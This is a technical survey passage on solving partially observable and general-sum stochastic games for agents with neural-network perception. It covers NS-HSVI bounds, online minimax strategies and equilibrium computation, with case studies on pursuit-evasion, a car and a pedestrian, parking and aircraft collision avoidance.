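A stage game is a single round of the game, with known values summarising the future. It differs from the matrix games of the fully observed model because player 1 makes one choice that applies to all the states it considers possible, while player 2 can choose differently in each state.

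In the earlier crossing example, suppose the car's network outputs "likely", and the car assigns probability 0.3 to the pedestrian being near the kerb and 0.7 to their being further back. If the pedestrian is near the kerb, the payoffs are those of the first matrix game. If the pedestrian sets off from further back, a car that drives on passes before they reach its path, but a car that has stopped has to wait for them.

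| | Near, waits | Near, crosses | Back, waits | Back, crosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car brakes | −2 | 0 | −2 | −3 |
| Car drives on | 0 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

If the car brakes with probability p, a pedestrian near the kerb holds it to the smaller of −2p and −10(1 − p). A pedestrian further back does best to cross, which gives the car −3p. The car's expected payoff is the average of the two cases:

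0.3 · min{−2p, −10(1 − p)} + 0.7 · (−3p)

This is largest at p = 5/6, where it equals −2.25. Always braking gives −2.7 and always driving on gives −3.

The pedestrian can limit the car's expected payoff to −2.25 by always crossing from further back and crossing with probability 3/4 from near the kerb. Both of the car's actions then give −2.25. If the car could see the pedestrian's position, it would drive on in the second case and get 0. Its average payoff would then be 0.3 × (−5/3) = −0.5, which is 1.75 higher than with the coarse label.

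### From a minimax to a "maxsup"

In general, player 1 chooses a distribution u₁ over its actions, and player 2 chooses a rule u₂ that gives a distribution over its own actions for every state. The minimax operator T backs up a value function V at a belief b:

[TV](b) = max over u₁ of min over u₂ of { E[r] + β · Σ P(a₁, o) · V(b′) }

Here E[r] is the expected immediate reward, and the sum runs over player 1's actions a₁ and the observations o (new local state and percept) that may follow. The updated belief b′ depends on a₁, o and u₂, since player 1 has to know how the opponent behaves to interpret what it sees.

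The formula is hard to evaluate because u₂ assigns a separate choice to each of infinitely many states, and changing any of these choices can change b′. Yan and colleagues prove that an equivalent form, which they call the maxsup operator, avoids both problems. In this form, player 1 commits in advance to a continuation plan for each pair of action and observation. The plan has an α-function, written α with the superscript a₁,o, which is one of the stored functions or a weighted mixture of them. If player 2 plays a₂ in state s, player 1's payoff is

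f(s, a₂) = Σ u₁(a₁) · { r(s, a₁, a₂) + β · Σ δ(s, a₁, a₂)(s′) · α^(a₁,o)(s′) }

where the outer sum runs over a₁ and the inner one over the possible next states s′, each of which produces an observation o. No belief appears in this payoff. Player 2 can simply pick the smallest of finitely many numbers in each state, and the backup becomes

[TV](b) = the largest average of min{f(s, a₂) over a₂} under b, over all u₁ and all plans

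By committing to a mixture of plans before u₂ is fixed, player 1 can do as well as in the minimax form, where it picks its continuation afterwards. The payoff is linear in the mixture and in u₂, so by a minimax theorem the order of the two choices does not matter. Without mixtures it could matter. In matching pennies, for example, a player who must announce a single side of the coin always loses.

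Yan and colleagues also prove that T is a contraction with factor β and that the value function is its only fixed point, so repeated backups converge as they do in simpler models.

### Backups as linear programs

For particle beliefs, a linear program computes the backup. In the crossing example, let v₁ and v₂ be the car's payoffs when the pedestrian is near and further back. The program is:

maximise 0.3v₁ + 0.7v₂

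subject to v₁ ≤ −2p, v₁ ≤ −10(1 − p), v₂ ≤ −2p, v₂ ≤ −3p and 0 ≤ p ≤ 1

The program expresses the minimum using one inequality for each combination of particle and opponent action. With 20 particles and two actions, it needs only 40 of these inequalities, even though the pedestrian has 2²⁰ (more than a million) fixed ways to respond.

Future payoffs add another kind of variable to the program. Player 1 chooses both the probability of each action and the weights with which it mixes α-functions afterwards. Multiplying these two quantities would make the program nonlinear, so Yan and colleagues use their product as the variable. For each pair of action and observation, the products must add up to the probability of the action. In their pursuit-evasion game, with 8 actions for the pursuer, 9 percepts and 515 stored α-functions, one backup can have up to 37,080 of these variables.

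The belief appears only in the quantity that the program maximises and not in the constraints. The feasible choices therefore form the same shape for every belief over states with a given percept, and a linear program always has an optimal solution at one of its finitely many corners. Each corner is a fixed plan, so finitely many α-functions describe the result of an exact backup at all beliefs. In the crossing example, only two corners matter:

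| Plan | α if near | α if further back | Best when the probability of "near" is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | −10 | 0 | Below 3/13 (about 0.23) |
| Brake with probability 5/6 | −5/3 | −5/2 | Above 3/13 |

Exact value iteration is possible in principle, but the number of α-functions grows explosively, as before. The one-sided version of NS-HSVI adds a single function at each selected belief. It solves the linear program there, fixes the resulting action probabilities and continuation plans, and applies the region backup from the single-agent method, with a minimum over the opponent's actions in each region. The new function is a valid lower bound at other beliefs too, because the minimum accounts for the opponent's best reply in every region, even where player 1's plan is a poor fit.

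The upper bound again consists of stored beliefs with limits on their values, plus a penalty for distance. Its linear program computes the opponent's action probabilities at each particle, and weights on the stored beliefs, that keep the payoff of each of player 1's actions as low as possible.

### Which belief to examine next

With a single agent, the search tries the action with the highest upper bound. In a game, both players may randomise, so the search must choose a strategy for each. It takes player 1's strategy from the stage game played with the upper bound and player 2's from the stage game played with the lower bound, so each player follows the estimate that is more favourable to it.

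These probabilities give the chance of each pair of action and observation. As in the single-agent method, the search follows the pair whose gap most exceeds the permitted gap, weighted by the pair's probability. The permitted gap ρ again starts at the target accuracy ε, but it grows slightly more slowly with the depth t of the search:

ρ(t + 1) = (ρ(t) − c)/β

where c is a positive constant smaller than (1 − β)ε.

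This choice of strategies makes the gaps shrink from the end of a path back to its start. Replacing player 1's best strategy in the lower game can only reduce the lower value, and replacing player 2's best strategy in the upper game can only raise the upper value. Under the chosen pair of strategies, the immediate rewards in the two games are equal and cancel, so the new gap at a belief is at most β times the average gap at the beliefs that follow. If the gaps at those beliefs are all at most ρ(t + 1), the gap at the current belief falls to at most ρ(t) − c.

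The constant c adds a tolerance, so beliefs very close to a finished one also count as finished. The single-agent method did not need this tolerance.

A path must end once the permitted gap exceeds the largest possible one, and most paths can stop earlier.

### What the termination theorem assumes

Yan and colleagues prove that, for any starting belief and any ε above zero, the algorithm stops with lower and upper bounds on the value that differ by at most ε. They assume the value exists, since games on uncountable state spaces may not have one.

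The proof also treats the space of beliefs as compact, which here means that finitely many small neighbourhoods cover it. The space of all beliefs over a continuum is not compact under the distance the proof uses, because two beliefs that put all their probability on different points are the maximum distance apart, however close the points are.

Particle beliefs avoid both difficulties. Play can reach only finitely many points within the maximum depth of the search, so the relevant beliefs form a compact set and the value provably exists. The implementation uses only particle beliefs, so the theorem applies to the experiments, apart from numerical error in the solvers. But the theorem gives no useful bound on the running time, and nearly all the experiments stopped at a time limit.

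### Pursuit and evasion

The first case study takes place in a square with sides of length 3, divided into nine cells. A pursuer can move one unit in any of eight directions, including diagonally, and an evader can move one unit in any of four. The pursuer's network has one hidden layer of 14 ReLUs and identifies which cell the pursuer is in. The pursuer never sees the evader. The pursuer receives a reward of 100 whenever both players are actually in the same cell, and play continues after a capture.

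Yan and colleagues trained two networks for this game, one of which learned the cell borders less accurately. The preimages of the more accurate network consist of 48 polytopes and those of the less accurate one consist of 50, so the number of polytopes is a poor indicator of a network's accuracy.

These are the results from 2023. The time limit was 15 minutes for the first run and 120 minutes for the others.

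| Game | Starting points | β | Time | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pursuer | 1 | 0.7 | 15 min | 5.07 | 9.18 |
| One pursuer | 1 | 0.7 | 120 min | 5.28 | 6.63 |
| One pursuer | 2 | 0.7 | 120 min | 4.53 | 11.57 |
| One pursuer | 1 | 0.8 | 120 min | 9.88 | 16.29 |
| One pursuer | 1 | 0.9 | 120 min | 22.39 | 58.91 |
| One pursuer, coarser network | 1 | 0.99 | 3 min | 34.97 | 35.97 |
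| Two pursuers | 1 | 0.7 | 120 min | 14.13 | 39.94 |

For scale, a single certain capture after eight moves is worth 100 × 0.7⁸, or about 5.8, when β = 0.7. The first two rows show the same game, where running the solver for 120 minutes instead of 15 cut the gap from 4.12 to 1.35, mostly by lowering the upper bound. The solver completed 169 searches in the first 15 minutes but only 95 more in the next 105, because the number of α-functions grew from 184 to 515 and made every linear program larger.

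In the game with two pursuers, one player controls both, and the pursuers can only move horizontally or vertically. The players have 64 joint actions, which slows the search and leaves a wide interval between the lower and upper bounds. Even so, the lower bound of 14.13 is above the upper bound of 6.63 for a single pursuer, so two pursuers provably do better in the cases tested.

Only the run with the coarser network converged before the time limit. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the smaller number of reachable regions. In this game, the pursuer's permitted actions depend on its perceived cell. In a corner, for example, it may not move towards either wall. In one simulation, the pursuer starts in the central cell, but the network classifies its position as a corner. Its first move takes it to the middle of one side, which the network classifies as another corner. Each error rules out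 moves that would have been possible, so the pursuer never visits some cells. The evader goes to one of them and stays there.

The algorithm therefore converged quickly because the pursuer had poor options, and its speed here does not show that it handles β = 0.99 well. The run ended with only five α-functions. The value of about 35 is small for this discount factor, since a pursuer who captured the evader in every round would collect 10,000.

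Yan and colleagues conclude from the simulations that the coarser network makes the pursuer considerably worse. The bounds in the table are consistent with this but do not prove it, because the two networks were never run with the same β. Since no reward is negative, raising β cannot lower the value, so the value with the more accurate network is at least 22.39 at β = 0.99 from the same start, which is still below 34.97. A run of the coarser network at β = 0.7 would have allowed a direct comparison.

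### The car and the pedestrian

The second case study is the crossing, with the pedestrian limited to an area of 20 by 10 metres. The car's local state is its speed, which takes one of 11 values from 0 to 30 km/h, and it can accelerate or brake at 3 m/s² or hold its speed. The pedestrian runs towards the road or back at 4.5 m/s. A time step lasts about 0.3 seconds. The reward is −200 in states where the two collide and 0 in all others.

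With these rewards, no value can be positive. For β = 0.7, all values must lie between −200/(1 − 0.7) = −666.67 and 0. But the published bounds start at 0 and 666.67. They fit the model if the program added 200 to the reward in every step, so that a collision gave 0 and every other state gave 200. Adding a constant to all rewards does not change which strategies are best, but it raises every value by 200/(1 − β). The paper does not mention such a shift. The starting upper bound of 1,000 for β = 0.8 fits it as well. Subtracting the shift gives bounds on the original scale:

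| β | Starting points | Published bounds after 120 min | Bounds with a crash reward of −200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 620.54 to 666.67 | −46.13 to 0 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 526.34 to 666.67 | −140.33 to 0 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 805.92 to 1,000 | −194.08 to 0 |

The upper bound stayed at its initial value of 0 in all of these runs. Yan and colleagues explain that they chose starting points from which an optimal strategy should be able to avoid a crash. If so, the true value is 0 and the upper bound was exact. But the algorithm did not prove this. An upper bound of 0 holds for any starting point, so proving that the car can stay safe would require the lower bound to reach 0.

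The lower bounds are weak guarantees of safety. With β = 0.7, a crash that is certain to happen four steps ahead carries a penalty of at least 200 × 0.7⁴ = 48.0, so the bound in the first row rules it out. A crash five steps ahead, about a second and a half into the future, carries a penalty of only 33.6 if it lasts one step, and the bound does not rule it out even if it is certain to happen. The bounds in the other two rows do not rule out even a guaranteed crash one step ahead, which carries a penalty of 140 and 160 respectively if it lasts one step.

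The strategies look better in simulation than they do from these numbers. Yan and colleagues simulated the car with a pedestrian who crossed steadily. The car avoided a collision when the network recognised the pedestrian's intention early. Some runs were also safe when recognition came late, but from one starting point the algorithm found no strategy in two hours that was always safe. There may be no such strategy, or the algorithm may have needed more time to find one.

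Finite one-sided games are already slow to solve, and Horák and colleagues allowed ten hours for theirs. When the player perceives through a neural network, the solver must also intersect polytopes for every new α-function. Yan and colleagues suggest speeding up the solver by merging adjacent polytopes or sampling possible futures.

### Playing the game with precomputed bounds

The bounds show what each player can secure, but to play well, a player also needs a way to choose an action in every situation. Storing a complete strategy in advance would take a lot of memory. *HSVI-based Online Minimax Strategies for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* instead computes the next action during play, using one linear program per stage for each player. NS-HSVI still has to run beforehand to compute the bounds.

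The uninformed player needs to do more than update its belief and solve the stage game again, because the update relies on an assumption about how the opponent acts, and the opponent may act differently. Suppose a wrong assumption leads the car in the earlier example to believe that the pedestrian is near the kerb with probability 0.1 instead of 0.3. Driving on appears to be worth −1, compared with −2.42 for braking with probability 5/6, so the car drives on. A pedestrian who caused this mistake can then step out from near the kerb, and the car gets −10.

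Continual resolving, a method from the 2017 poker program DeepStack, prevents this. Earlier work by Horák and colleagues adapted it to finite one-sided games. The player carries forward an α-function as well as a belief. At each stage, it adds one constraint per particle to the linear program, requiring the payoff there to be at least the α-function's value. In the example, the α-function of the original plan is −5/3 near the kerb and −5/2 further back. The constraint v₁ ≥ −5/3 requires both −2p ≥ −5/3 and −10(1 − p) ≥ −5/3. The only solution is p = 5/6, so the car keeps to its original plan despite its mistaken belief.

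One stage of play has these steps:

1. Solve the linear program with the extra constraints and draw an action from the resulting probabilities.
2. Observe the new local state and percept.
3. Replace the α-function with the mixture that the program had chosen for this action and observation.
4. Update the belief as if the opponent had chosen uniformly among its actions.

The uniform assumption in the last step is deliberately unrealistic. It gives every possible action of the opponent a positive probability, so the true state always remains on the list of particles. This matters because the constraints protect only the states on that list. In the finite version by Horák and colleagues, the belief could exclude the true state and even become empty. The safer assumption can make the list long, which makes the linear programs larger.

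The proof compares this strategy with a truncated one that follows the procedure for t stages and then acts at random. From every state on the list, the truncated strategy achieves at least the value of the α-function minus βᵗ(U − L), where U and L are the largest and smallest possible totals. The subtracted term goes to zero as t grows, so following the procedure from the start secures the precomputed lower bound against every opponent. If NS-HSVI reached its target accuracy, that bound is within ε of the game's value.

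DeepStack used trained neural networks to estimate what the opponent could expect in each of its possible situations, which it needed to know. Here the lower bound replaces those estimates, so the guarantee does not depend on how good a learned estimate is.

The informed player, player 2, knows the state but must still consider what player 1 believes. In the crossing example, a pedestrian near the kerb crosses with probability 3/4 because the car cannot tell where the pedestrian is. If the car could see the position, the pedestrian's best probability of crossing would be 1/6. Player 2 therefore keeps an estimate of player 1's belief, called the inferred belief, starting from the initial belief that both players know. At each stage, player 2 solves the stage game for the upper bound at the inferred belief, acts according to the true state, and then updates the inferred belief using player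 1's action, the new percept and its own strategy.

This strategy limits player 1 to the precomputed upper bound at the initial belief. The guarantee holds even when the inferred belief is wrong, which it often will be because player 1 updates its own belief with the uniform assumption. However, the strategy does not take full advantage of an opponent who plays badly.

A strategy computed for the fully observed game can be far from optimal for player 2, although the paper also suggests that any method for fully observed games could provide a near-optimal one. Such a strategy only guarantees that player 1 gets no more than the fully observed value, which can be much higher than the value of the one-sided game. In the crossing example, the pedestrian's strategy from the fully observed game is to cross from near the kerb with probability 1/6. The car can then drive on and expect −0.5, whereas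 a better pedestrian strategy would have held it to −2.25.

The experiment again uses a pursuit-evasion game with β = 0.7. The offline computation, limited to two hours, gave a lower bound of 5.0699 and an upper bound of 6.0665. The pursuer's online strategy therefore secures at least the lower bound, and the evader's concedes at most the upper bound. In the published snapshots of play, the pursuer tends to head for the possible evader positions with the highest lower bounds, and it can eventually catch the evader with positive probability. At one stage, the pursuer's belief includes a state that is missing from the evader's inferred belief. The paper reports neither average rewards over repeated games nor computing time per stage. Its evidence that online play is fast is the size of the linear programs, which grows linearly with the number of states in the current belief.

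### When both players are partly blind

The one-sided model does not fit two cars that each rely on a neural network, unless we pessimistically assume that one of them is fully informed. Some restrictions on what the players keep private make the two-sided problem easier.

In the simplest case, neither player sees the state, but both see the same signals and actions, so they share a single belief about the state. *Limit Value in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games with Vanishing Stage Duration* (2024) shows that a finite game with public signals is equivalent to a fully observed game whose states are these shared beliefs.

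Horák and Bosanský (2019), in *Solving Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Public Observations*, study games in which each player has its own uncertainty but observations are public, so each can reconstruct the other's belief. The value is convex in the maximiser's belief and concave in the minimiser's. Their algorithm closely approximates the value of games with hundreds of states. Yan and colleagues name this class of games as a candidate for extension to neural perception. The assumption of public observations would suit two cars that broadcast their networks' labels to each other, but it is harder to justify for an attacker and a defender.

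Other methods handle private observations on both sides. *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2022) gives a version of HSVI that provably converges for a finite horizon. *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and colleagues, 2025) turns such a game into an ordinary stochastic game without changing its value or its optimal strategies. A player's move in the new game is a decision rule that gives action probabilities for every private history. Each player tracks the set of situations consistent with its own past rules, whatever the opponent has done. Point-based value iteration on the new game matched or outperformed earlier methods on standard test problems. The construction requires finitely many states, actions and observations, and a fixed number of rounds.

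*Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) considers games without a final round. It replaces each player with a virtual one who sees only what both players know. The virtual player chooses a prescription, which assigns an action to every piece of private information the real player might have. If a car has three actions and its private information is one of three labels, there are 3³ = 27 prescriptions. If its private information is its last three labels, there are 27 possible combinations and 3²⁷ prescriptions, or about 7.6 trillion.

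No published method appears to combine neural perception with private information on both sides. Directly extending the work by Escudie and colleagues would require tracking both players' growing private histories as well as distributions over continuous positions.

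## Players whose goals are not opposed

Suppose an aircraft is descending at 5 feet per second while another, 50 feet above it, climbs at the same speed. The two are safe once they are 100 feet apart vertically, and each pilot can accelerate up or down at 3 ft/s². If they accelerate away from each other, the gap is 107 feet after three seconds. In a zero-sum analysis for the lower pilot, the upper pilot is assumed to want a collision. The upper aircraft then always matches the lower one's acceleration, so the gap grows by only 10 feet per second and takes five seconds to reach 100 feet. If the aircraft will pass each other in four seconds, the lower pilot cannot guarantee safety under this assumption, although two pilots who both want to avoid a collision can easily do so.

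*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) makes the same objection to strategic logics in general. These logics require a strategy to work against everything the other agents might do, including actions that would harm those agents themselves. The alternative is to give each agent its own objective and look for an equilibrium.

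### Equilibria of unequal worth

Suppose aircraft A is slightly higher than aircraft B, and each pilot must choose once between climbing and descending. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first.

| | B descends | B climbs |
|---|---|---|
| A climbs | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| A descends | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. "A climbs, B descends" is a Nash equilibrium, and so is "A descends, B climbs", in which the aircraft have to cross each other's altitude. In a third equilibrium, A climbs with probability 1/4, B descends with probability 1/4, and each gets an average payoff of 3/4.

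Yan and colleagues look for an equilibrium with the highest social welfare, which is the sum of the players' expected payoffs. This sum is 6, 2 and 1.5 in the three equilibria.

A can guarantee itself an expected payoff of 3/4, even against a hostile B, by climbing with probability 1/4. That is a quarter of what A gets in the best equilibrium, but the equilibrium payoff depends on B playing the same equilibrium. If A climbs because it expects the best equilibrium, and B climbs because it expects the other one, both get 0.

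A correlated equilibrium reduces this risk by adding a signal. For example, a controller could draw one of the joint actions at random and tell each pilot only its own part. The result is a correlated equilibrium if neither pilot can gain by disobeying while the other obeys. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so the best correlated equilibrium is at least as good as the best Nash equilibrium.

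An example from Kwiatkowska and colleagues shows how a shared signal can raise every player's payoff. Three cars meet at an intersection, and the second car's path conflicts with those of the other two. A car gets 5 for proceeding safely and −5 for yielding to another, all three get −10 if everyone yields, and accidents carry a penalty of 100 or 1,000. In the Nash equilibrium with the most equal payoffs, all three cars yield most of the time, and each gets between −9 and −10. With a shared signal, the second car can go half the time and the other two can go the rest of the time, which gives each car an average of 0.

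In games with several rounds, some Nash equilibria rely on threats that nobody would carry out. Suppose A now moves first, B sees the move, and B has announced that it will climb whatever A does. A's best reply is to descend, and both get 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, but if A climbed anyway, B would do better to descend and get 3. A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats because its strategies must form an equilibrium after every possible history, including those that never occur if everyone follows the strategies.

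### Why the horizon is fixed

Yan and colleagues add up undiscounted rewards over a fixed number of rounds, K. They chose a finite horizon partly because of undecidability and partly because nobody knew whether infinite-horizon Nash equilibria always exist in concurrent stochastic games. On the second point they cite *Mixed Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Terminal-Reward Games* (Bouyer, Markey and Stan, 2014).

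Whether that problem is still open depends on how the players value the future. For finite games with discounting, it had already been solved. *General-Sum Markov Games with Borel Spaces* (Saldi, Arslan and Yüksel, 2024) traces the result to Fink, who extended Shapley's theorem to players with separate objectives and proved that a stationary equilibrium always exists.

*Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (Neyman, 2026) reports that, without discounting, all finite two-player games have strategies that come arbitrarily close to an equilibrium whenever play lasts long enough, which Vieille proved in 2000. Such strategies also exist for some special classes of games with more players, but whether they exist for all finite games is still an open problem. If the players may receive private signals throughout the game, approximate correlated equilibria always exist.

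Exact equilibria can fail to exist when players receive their rewards at the end of play, as Bouyer, Markey and Stan note in *Stochastic Equilibria under Imprecise Deviations in Terminal-Reward Concurrent Games* (2016). The 2014 paper proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether such a game has an exact equilibrium, or whether it has one that meets a given condition on social welfare. Finding the best equilibrium is therefore hard even when one is known to exist. *Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games* (2026) shows that an approximate version of the problem of finding an equilibrium with prescribed payoffs is decidable in games that end with probability 1.

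A continuous state space adds another obstacle, because a stationary equilibrium may not exist. Levy (2013), in *Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium*, constructs a discounted game with finitely many actions and deterministic moves that has no stationary equilibrium, not even an approximate one. Each move deletes the first digit of an infinite binary sequence, much as each round of the earlier doubling game deletes the first binary digit of x, so simple piecewise linear movement is unlikely to prevent the problem. Saldi and colleagues point out that equilibria that depend on the history of play do exist under mild conditions.

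Fixing the starting state avoids Levy's obstacle. If each move has finitely many possible outcomes, play from one state can reach only countably many others, and discounted games with countably many states do have stationary equilibria. *Costly Comparison and Informational Inertia* (2025) uses this argument for an economic model. The argument also applies to discounted neuro-symbolic games, where it proves that a stationary equilibrium exists but does not provide a way to compute it.

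The earlier bound on the rewards after round n also applies to equilibria. If the players follow an equilibrium of the first n rounds and play arbitrarily afterwards, a player who deviates can gain only in the later rounds. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, this gain is at most βⁿ/(1 − β).

### How backward induction goes wrong

With a fixed initial state and K rounds, the game is a finite tree, and backward induction always finds a subgame-perfect equilibrium. It starts at the end of the tree, where the payoffs are known. At each earlier history, the players face a one-round game whose payoffs are that round's rewards plus the expected payoffs from later rounds. The algorithm solves this game, records the players' payoffs and moves back one round.

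All equilibria of a one-round zero-sum game have the same value, so the algorithm can pick any of them. In other games the choice matters, and the obvious rule is to pick the equilibrium with the highest social welfare each time.

Yan and colleagues prove that this rule can give an arbitrarily bad result. In a simplified version of their example, agent 1 can stop the game in the first round, which gives 1 to itself and −99 to agent 2. Otherwise they play this second round:

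| | Agent 2: left | Agent 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: up | 0, 8 | 0, 0 |
| Agent 1: down | 0, 0 | 5, 2 |

"Up, left" and "down, right" are equilibria with totals of 8 and 7. In the remaining equilibria, agent 2 goes left, agent 1 randomises, and the total is below 8. Backward induction picks "up, left". Agent 1 then expects 0 from continuing and 1 from stopping, so it stops, and the total is −98. If backward induction had picked "down, right", agent 1 would have expected 5 from continuing, and the total would have been 7.

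Both outcomes are subgame-perfect equilibria. Replacing −99 with ever lower numbers makes the loss grow without limit, while the better equilibrium is still worth 7. The rule fails because it uses only the total, whereas agent 1's decision in the first round depends on its own share. A signal does not help because "up, left" is also the best correlated equilibrium of the second round.

In this example, no equilibrium is best at every point. The best one from the start requires "down, right", but once the second round begins, "up, left" has a higher total. "The best equilibrium" therefore has a clear meaning only for a particular starting state.

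### Solving the whole tree at once

The exact method finds all the strategies together. It first unfolds the game from the starting state. At each history, it runs the perception network to get the agents' percepts, looks up the permitted actions, and adds a branch for every joint action and every possible outcome.

The method then writes one optimisation problem for the entire tree. The unknowns at each history h are the agents' action probabilities μ₁ and μ₂ and their expected future payoffs V₁ and V₂. For a joint action α = (a₁, a₂), agent i expects

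Zᵢ(h, α) = rᵢ(h, α) + Σ P(h′ | h, α) · Vᵢ(h′)

where rᵢ is the immediate reward and the sum runs over the histories h′ that can follow. The equilibrium conditions are

Vᵢ(h) = Σ μ₁(a₁) · μ₂(a₂) · Zᵢ(h, (a₁, a₂))

V₁(h) ≥ Σ μ₂(a₂) · Z₁(h, (a₁, a₂)) for every action a₁

and the corresponding inequality for agent 2. The equation makes V the payoff of the chosen strategies, and the inequalities ensure that no single action would do better. The solver maximises V₁ + V₂ at the starting state only, so in the example it would choose "down, right". Yan and colleagues prove that the solutions of these conditions are exactly the subgame-perfect equilibria, and that the optimal solutions are the ones with the highest social welfare.

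The equation multiplies three unknowns because Z contains the payoffs of later histories, so the program is nonlinear and much harder to solve to a guaranteed optimum than a linear program of the same size. Correlated equilibria replace the product μ₁ · μ₂ with one probability for each joint action, but these probabilities still multiply unknown future payoffs.

The program also grows exponentially with the horizon. Suppose each pilot has three actions and nothing is random. With a horizon of K rounds, the tree has (9ᴷ − 1)/8 histories at which the pilots must act, and each history adds at most 8 variables and 34 constraints.

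| Rounds | Histories with a decision | Variables | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 820 | 6,560 | 27,880 |
| 8 | 5,380,840 | about 43 million | about 183 million |

Every random change in an agent's memory adds more branches.

### Frozen subgame improvement

Yan and colleagues therefore propose an approximation that improves the strategies along one path at a time:

1. Find any subgame-perfect equilibrium by backward induction.
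2. Pick a history that ends one round before the end of the game, for example at random.
3. Freeze the strategies and payoffs at every history that is not on the path to it.
4. Solve the nonlinear program for the histories on the path, using the frozen payoffs as constants.
5. Insert the new strategies into the tree and return to step 2, stopping after a chosen number of repetitions.

With three actions per pilot and eight rounds, step 4 has at most 64 variables instead of 43 million.

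The strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium after every repetition. An agent's payoff from any history depends only on what happens later, so changing strategies on the path cannot change payoffs in the frozen branches that lead away from it. The small program enforces the equilibrium conditions on the path. Social welfare at the start never falls, because the old strategies satisfy the small program's conditions and the solver can always return them.

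In the example above, a single repetition is enough. The path contains both rounds, so the solver can switch to "down, right" and let agent 1 continue.

However, the method may never reach the best equilibrium. Suppose that continuing leads with equal probability to one of two copies of the second round, and that stopping now gives agent 1 a payoff of 3. Both copies start at "up, left", so agent 1 stops and the total is −96. If only one copy switches to "down, right", agent 1 expects 2.5 from continuing and still stops. If both switch, continuing is worth 5 and the total rises to 7. Each path passes through only one copy, so no single repetition can raise the total. The method can reach the better equilibrium only if the solver happens to switch one copy, even though this brings no benefit, and a later repetition switches the other. Therefore, a total that has stopped rising does not prove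 that the method has found an optimum.

Freezing also does not remove the exponential growth, because step 1 must still build the whole tree and solve a game at every history. The implementation reduces this work by making strategies depend only on the current state and the time, so histories that reach the same state in the same round share a node. It then frees not just a single path but all the histories that lead to a chosen state.

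### Parking

The first experiment has two cars and two parking spots on a 5-by-4 grid with one-way rules and forbidden cells. Car 1 moves two cells at a time and car 2 moves one. Each car loses 1 per round until it parks, and each loses 20 if they crash. In one version, car 2 gets a bonus of 5.5 for passing through a particular cell early on. Both cars perceive their cells exactly, so this experiment tests the equilibrium algorithms without a neural network.

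| Equilibrium | Bonus | Total with backward induction | Total with frozen subgame improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | No | −5.0 | −5.0 |
| Nash | Yes | −5.0 | −4.5 |
| Correlated, 8 rounds | Yes | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Correlated, 6 rounds | Yes | −2.5 | Higher |

In the last row, backward induction sends car 2 to collect its bonus and car 1 to the nearest spot. Car 2 then runs out of time to reach the other spot. Frozen subgame improvement finds an equilibrium in which both cars park.

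The games are small, with 258 states for six rounds and 386 for eight. Backward induction took 0.6 to 4.9 seconds, and the improvement step took 0.2 to 3.8 seconds when it freed 16% to 37% of the tree.

### Two aircraft

VCAS[2] is the two-aircraft model that Yan and colleagues adapted from Akintunde and colleagues. The environment state contains the intruder's altitude relative to the other aircraft, the ownship, as well as both climb rates and the time t until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. Each of the networks' nine advisories permits two accelerations. "Do not climb", for example, permits −7.33 and −9.33 ft/s². The pilot can also ignore the advisory by choosing zero acceleration.

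The pilot's trust level rises or falls by one step, depending on whether the pilot complies, but with probability ε it stays the same.

To compare equilibria with zero-sum strategies, Yan and colleagues used the relative altitude at a chosen moment as both pilots' reward, then reversed the sign of the intruder's reward for the zero-sum version. The equilibrium strategies reached a safe separation within a shorter horizon than the zero-sum ones. Pilots with identical rewards have no conflict, so the experiment compares full cooperation with full opposition.

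In the other experiments, the pilots also value trust and fuel. The aircraft start in the position described at the beginning of this section, and both pilots start with full trust. These are some of the results from 2022, all computed with backward induction:

| ε (ownship, intruder) | Seconds | States | Time to build the tree | Time to find Nash equilibrium | Time to find correlated equilibrium | Altitude gap (feet) | Advisories ignored |
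|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 2 | 100 | 0.06 s | 0.1 s | 0.05 s | 82 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | 3 | 836 | 0.6 s | 0.7 s | 0.3 s | 123 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | 4 | 6,997 | 37 s | 8.0 s | 1.8 s | 199 | 25% |
| 0.1, 0 | 4 | 16,028 | 274 s | 14 s | 3.3 s | 199 | 20% |
| 0.1, 0.2 | 4 | 36,639 | 1,497 s | 27 s | 5.8 s | 199 | 20% |

The 82 feet in the first row is the gap that two pilots reach in two seconds by accelerating apart at 3 ft/s². This gap is below the 100-foot limit for a near collision, so even cooperating pilots may have too little time to avoid one.

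The gap of 199 feet follows from the reward. Up to 200 feet, the pilots' reward rises with the gap and with their trust. Above 200 feet, only a fuel penalty remains, so they do better at 199 feet than at 201. With four seconds available, they ignore some advisories and stop just short of 200 feet. A modeller who wanted a gap of at least 200 feet would have to extend the reward above that height.

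Yan and colleagues write that correlated equilibria are generally faster to compute with backward induction, because each one-round game needs only a linear program. This was true in the aircraft game, but in the parking game correlated equilibria took more than three times as long to compute as Nash equilibria. Both kinds of equilibrium gave the same altitudes and the same share of ignored advisories in the aircraft game.

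Building the tree took most of the time in the larger aircraft games. Each extra second multiplied the number of states by between 8 and 13, and the largest tree took 25 minutes to build. The model allows up to 40 seconds before the aircraft meet, far longer than this method can handle. The published results for frozen subgame improvement come only from the parking game, so they do not show how much it would improve equilibria in a game with neural perception.

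### Paths instead of regions

Value iteration over regions needs the network's preimages, but the tree needs only the network's output at the states in the tree, which is quick to compute even for the aircraft networks. The optimisation does not involve the networks, so neither they nor the aircraft's movement has to be piecewise linear.

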